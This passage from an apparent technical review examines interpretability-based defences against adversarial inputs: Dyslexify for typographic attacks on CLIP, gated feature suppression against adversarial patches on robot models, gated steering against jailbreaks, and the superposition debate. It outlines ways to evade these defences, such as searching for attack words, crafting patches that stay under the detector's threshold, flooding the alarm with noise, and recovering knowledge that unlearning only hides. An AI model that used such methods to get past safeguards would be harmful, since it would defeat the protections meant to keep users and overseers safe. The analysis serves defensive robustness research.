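| Food-101, ordinary | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, ordinary | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

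Dyslexify classifies 70.0% of all 1,290 attacked photographs correctly, and Defense-Prefix 65.9%. These totals depend mostly on RTA-100, however, and Dyslexify leads on PAINT by just five photographs. Defense-Prefix leads by 22 points on the Disentangling set, which is too large a gap to be chance, so each method seems to stop some attacks that the other misses.

WhyLesionCLIP is a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, false labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%. On a set with seven possible diagnoses, the labels lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and Dyslexify recovered only 4.9 of the 16.2 points. Removing the heads raised accuracy on the unaltered images of that set from 35.7% to 40.2%.

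### Searching for words that still work

Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that researchers normally test defences with adaptive attacks, but call such a test "not feasible" for Dyslexify. They argue that text attacks have no gradient, so nobody can optimise one against this defence.

An attacker can search without a gradient, as Square Attack shows. Someone with a copy of the defended model could try many words, positions, sizes, fonts and colours, and keep whatever works. In the published test, the attacker gets one blind attempt per image, using the name of a random wrong class in a random place and one of three common fonts.

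An attacker who searches for an effective word might succeed much more often than one who adds a single random word. With Dyslexify, ViT-L correctly classifies 79.5% of ordinary images and 72.2% of images with added text, so one random word overturns about 9% of its correct answers. If each further word had the same independent chance of success, trying 20 words one at a time would overturn about 85%. The true figure would be lower because some images are hard to misread whatever the word, but it could still be several times 9%. Measuring it on a hundred images would take only a few thousand runs of the model.

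An attacker could also make some use of gradients to find lettering that the remaining heads carry to the class token. The choice of a word is discrete, but the colour and opacity of its letters can vary continuously, and the defended CLIP is a fixed network that gradients pass through normally.

Dyslexify has a more basic limitation in image-reading chatbots such as LLaVA, which pass patch tokens to a language model rather than relying on the class token alone. Dyslexify leaves the patch tokens unchanged, so text in the picture can still reach the language model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results therefore apply to classification with CLIP and provide little evidence about the chatbots in which a written instruction could do more harm than a wrong label.

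### A feature that responds to a patch

Dyslexify suppresses the same heads for every image, whereas *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, October 2026) suppresses part of the network only when it detects a possible attack. The defense protects vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The attack is a patch in the camera image, computed to push the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. Horiba and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, on ten simulated tasks.

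Horiba and colleagues look for the patch's effect with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in a layer as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder finds

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each dⱼ is a fixed direction and zⱼ is the strength of that feature at the moment. For π0.5, the autoencoder keeps the 12 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. This is the rule of k-winners-take-all, used here to describe a network instead of defending it.

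They trained the autoencoder on runs without an attack. Then they made ten runs in which the patch appeared and disappeared at random, and chose the feature whose strength most consistently rose and fell with it. When they suppressed randomly chosen features from deeper layers instead, some also helped, but none as much as the selected one.

The alarm is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes the probability p of an attack from the activations in an earlier layer:

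p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If p exceeds a threshold, a gate g switches from 0 to 1, and the defence replaces the activations with

h − g × λ × z × d,

where z and d are the strength and direction of the selected feature. The best values of λ were only 0.2 to 0.3. If the feature has a strength of 5 and λ is 0.2, the defence subtracts 1 and leaves 4, so it turns the feature down without removing it.

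For π0.5, the probe detected the patch in 82% to 85% of the frames that contained it and raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 0.7% of the others, or two or three false alarms in a run of about 500 steps.

### Success with and without the gate

In the main tests, the patch appeared for 3 or 10 intervals of ten frames each. Horiba and colleagues also tested a patch that stayed in view throughout. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which the robot completed its task. In the last column, the gate opens exactly when the patch is present.

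| Model and attack | No defence | Constant suppression | Gated suppression | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no attack | 54.4% | 35.2% | 54.6% | – |
| π0.5, 3 intervals | 46.8% | 9.4% | 49.2% | 52.2% |
| π0.5, 10 intervals | 26.0% | 16.2% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| π0.5, always in view | 12.4% | 7.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA, no attack | 41.4% | 19.0% | 36.6% | – |
| SmolVLA, 3 intervals | 18.6% | 18.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
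| SmolVLA, 10 intervals | 6.2% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA, always in view | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

If the feature is suppressed at all, the gate is clearly worth having, because π0.5 loses 19 points under constant suppression when there is no attack, and the gate avoids that loss completely. It is less certain that the defence improves on doing nothing. The best result is the rise from 26.0% to 32.4% for π0.5 under the heavier attack. With 500 runs on each side, the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12 points. The other three gains under intermittent attack, of 1.0 to 2.4 points, are all smaller than their standard errors. The imperfect gate also beat the perfect one by 3.2 points in one row, which is probably due to chance and gives an idea of how noisy the table is.

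For SmolVLA, the defence gains 1.4 points under the heavier attack and loses 4.8 points without one. If p is the share of runs under attack, the defence breaks even when

1.4 × p = 4.8 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 4.8/6.2, or about 77%. Unless more than three quarters of its runs are under attack, the robot does better without the defence. Under the lighter attack, the break-even share is 83%. The 4.8-point loss is itself uncertain, with a standard error of about 3 points, but there is no sign of a benefit large enough to outweigh even a small cost. Part of the loss may come from false alarms, since the threshold for SmolVLA allowed them in up to 2% of frames, or about ten in a run of 500 steps.

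The defence helped much more against a different patch, an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper. With ten intervals, this picture reduced π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, and gated suppression raised it to 33.6%, a gain too large to be explained by sampling error. But Horiba and colleagues had trained a new probe on this patch. The result also casts doubt on the strength of the main attack, since an ordinary picture did far more damage than the pattern computed to mislead the robot.

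### An attacker who knows about the alarm

The last row for each model shows what happens when an attacker responds to the defence in the simplest way, by leaving the patch in place. A sticker on a table would stay in view for longer than ten frames. With the patch always in view, gated suppression lowered π0.5's success from 12.4% to 9.0%, and a perfect gate lowered it further. Suppression apparently helps the robot get through short disturbances, but prolonged suppression does harm of its own, with or without an attack.

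A more capable attacker could change the patch. Horiba and colleagues computed one patch for each model and used it both to train the probe and to test it, so the detection rates apply to a pattern that the probe had already seen. The probe's response to other patches was erratic. It flagged 100% of frames with random noise, 6% with a white square and 2% with a black one. An attacker with a copy of the system could compute a new patch that misdirects the robot while keeping p below the threshold, by raising

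L(movements) − c × p,

where L measures the error in the movements and c sets the importance of staying undetected. Both terms have usable gradients. Carlini and Wagner defeated a detector of this general kind in 2017, and Horiba and colleagues report no such test.

An attacker could also exploit the alarm itself. A patch of random noise would keep the gate open and suppression on, and π0.5 completes only 35.2% of its tasks under constant suppression even when nothing else is wrong. This attack does less damage than the original patch, but it requires no access to the model and no computation.

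Any defence that suppresses parts of the network only when an alarm goes off can be attacked in two ways. An attacker can evade the alarm and fool the original network, or set off the alarm and fool the reduced one, and will choose whichever is easier. Waiting for an alarm protects performance on ordinary inputs, but it can't make the system more robust than the easier of these two attacks allows.

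### Gated steering of language models

Similar methods exist for language models, where the attack is usually a jailbreak prompt. Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, or removes one, to make a behaviour more or less likely. A defender can strengthen features associated with refusal to make the model refuse more often. Horiba and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that this improves resistance to jailbreaks but can worsen the model's performance on harmless prompts.

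Conditional activation steering, introduced in 2025, deals with that problem by steering only when it detects signs of a certain kind of request in the model's activations. Related work from the same year used a separate classifier to judge whether a prompt was safe, and steering only on unsafe prompts reduced the harm to ordinary use. A third method, for models that accept images, removes directions associated with harmful answers and adjusts the amount for each input instead of switching the removal on or off.

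Both the gate and the steering direction usually require training on examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could do both jobs without this training. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a gate made from them would tend to miss more attacks or raise more false alarms than a trained one.

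Any prompt the classifier labels harmless goes to the original, unprotected model, so the classifier's errors on deliberately misleading prompts matter more than its average accuracy. Researchers have broken most of the recent language-model defences they have tested with adaptive attacks.

Suppression can also leave the unwanted ability in place. Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An attacker who bypasses whatever hides the knowledge can recover it.

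### Whether a component has only one job

The harm that constant suppression did in the robot tests shows that the selected feature matters for ordinary control as well as responding to patches. This isn't surprising, because the autoencoder learned its features from runs without a patch. Whether a defender can do better depends on how networks store information, which researchers currently disagree about.

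On one account, networks have more concepts to represent than they have neurons, so they store them as overlapping directions. This is called superposition. If concept i has the activation aᵢ and the direction vᵢ, then a later layer that tries to read concept j obtains

aⱼ + sum over all other concepts i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. On ordinary inputs few concepts are active at once, so the second part is small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 1,000 concepts each overlap with concept j by 0.05 and the attacker shifts each by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the reading changes by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, as though concept j itself had appeared. The tiny changes add up, as in FGSM.

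In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main reason adversarial inputs exist. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks that used more superposition were more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks trained without it had about twice as much overlap between features. In a real image classifier, a ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Sparse autoencoders described the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. They could not show that reducing superposition makes a real network robust because, as they acknowledge, nobody has a way to change it directly.

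Less overlap could be a by-product of adversarial training. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same small networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of them. With fewer features to store, there is less overlap. Tsipras and colleagues also found that robust training ignores weak evidence. Elimadi's set-up makes the outcome likely, though, because the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones and the attack could change a weak feature by several times its maximum value.

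Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, reach a more moderate conclusion, that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial inputs but that a network without it could still be vulnerable. For a simple linear network, they derived the best possible attack from the overlaps between its classes. PGD found almost the same perturbation, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When they made the overlaps in two networks more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between the networks rose from 5% to 98%.

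*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts in this way. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire, as Gorton and Lewis did when they wrote their paper. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

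The essay also reinterprets a famous example of mixing, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. The summary also quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

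Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of the claim. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once. This is compatible with one neuron serving different purposes at different times. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Switching it off would affect both of these unrelated facts, even though its output has one meaning.

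Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons matter at any moment in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of a language model to zero, separately for each piece of text, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single dominant role, but some have several. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of these neurons has one clear role, a defender would have a great many to examine.

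The two accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest, because they partly concern different places in a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer layer adds its output, but not in MLP neurons. Horiba and colleagues suppress a direction in the residual stream, which is where overlap with other concepts is most likely if Linsefors is right.

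The neuron studies also describe responses to ordinary text, whereas an attack can produce combinations of activations that ordinary inputs never do. A network whose neurons are easy to interpret could therefore still be easy to fool. Cammarata has retrained an image classifier, InceptionV1, with small changes to its design, and reports that people can easily interpret at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer. Attacking that network with AutoAttack would be a good test of whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial inputs. If its robust accuracy were as low as that of other ordinarily trained networks, then either superposition is probably not the main cause, or the network contains more superposition than its neurons suggest.

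Suppression would be more predictable if each component had a single job, but it could still make the model worse at ordinary tasks. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, each weak feature has one job, and removing these features still lowers clean accuracy. Dyslexify removes heads that do little besides reading, and the model loses much of its ability to read. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because several paths through the network lead to the same answer. If attacks can also use several paths, removing the few components that carried one attack will leave other paths open.
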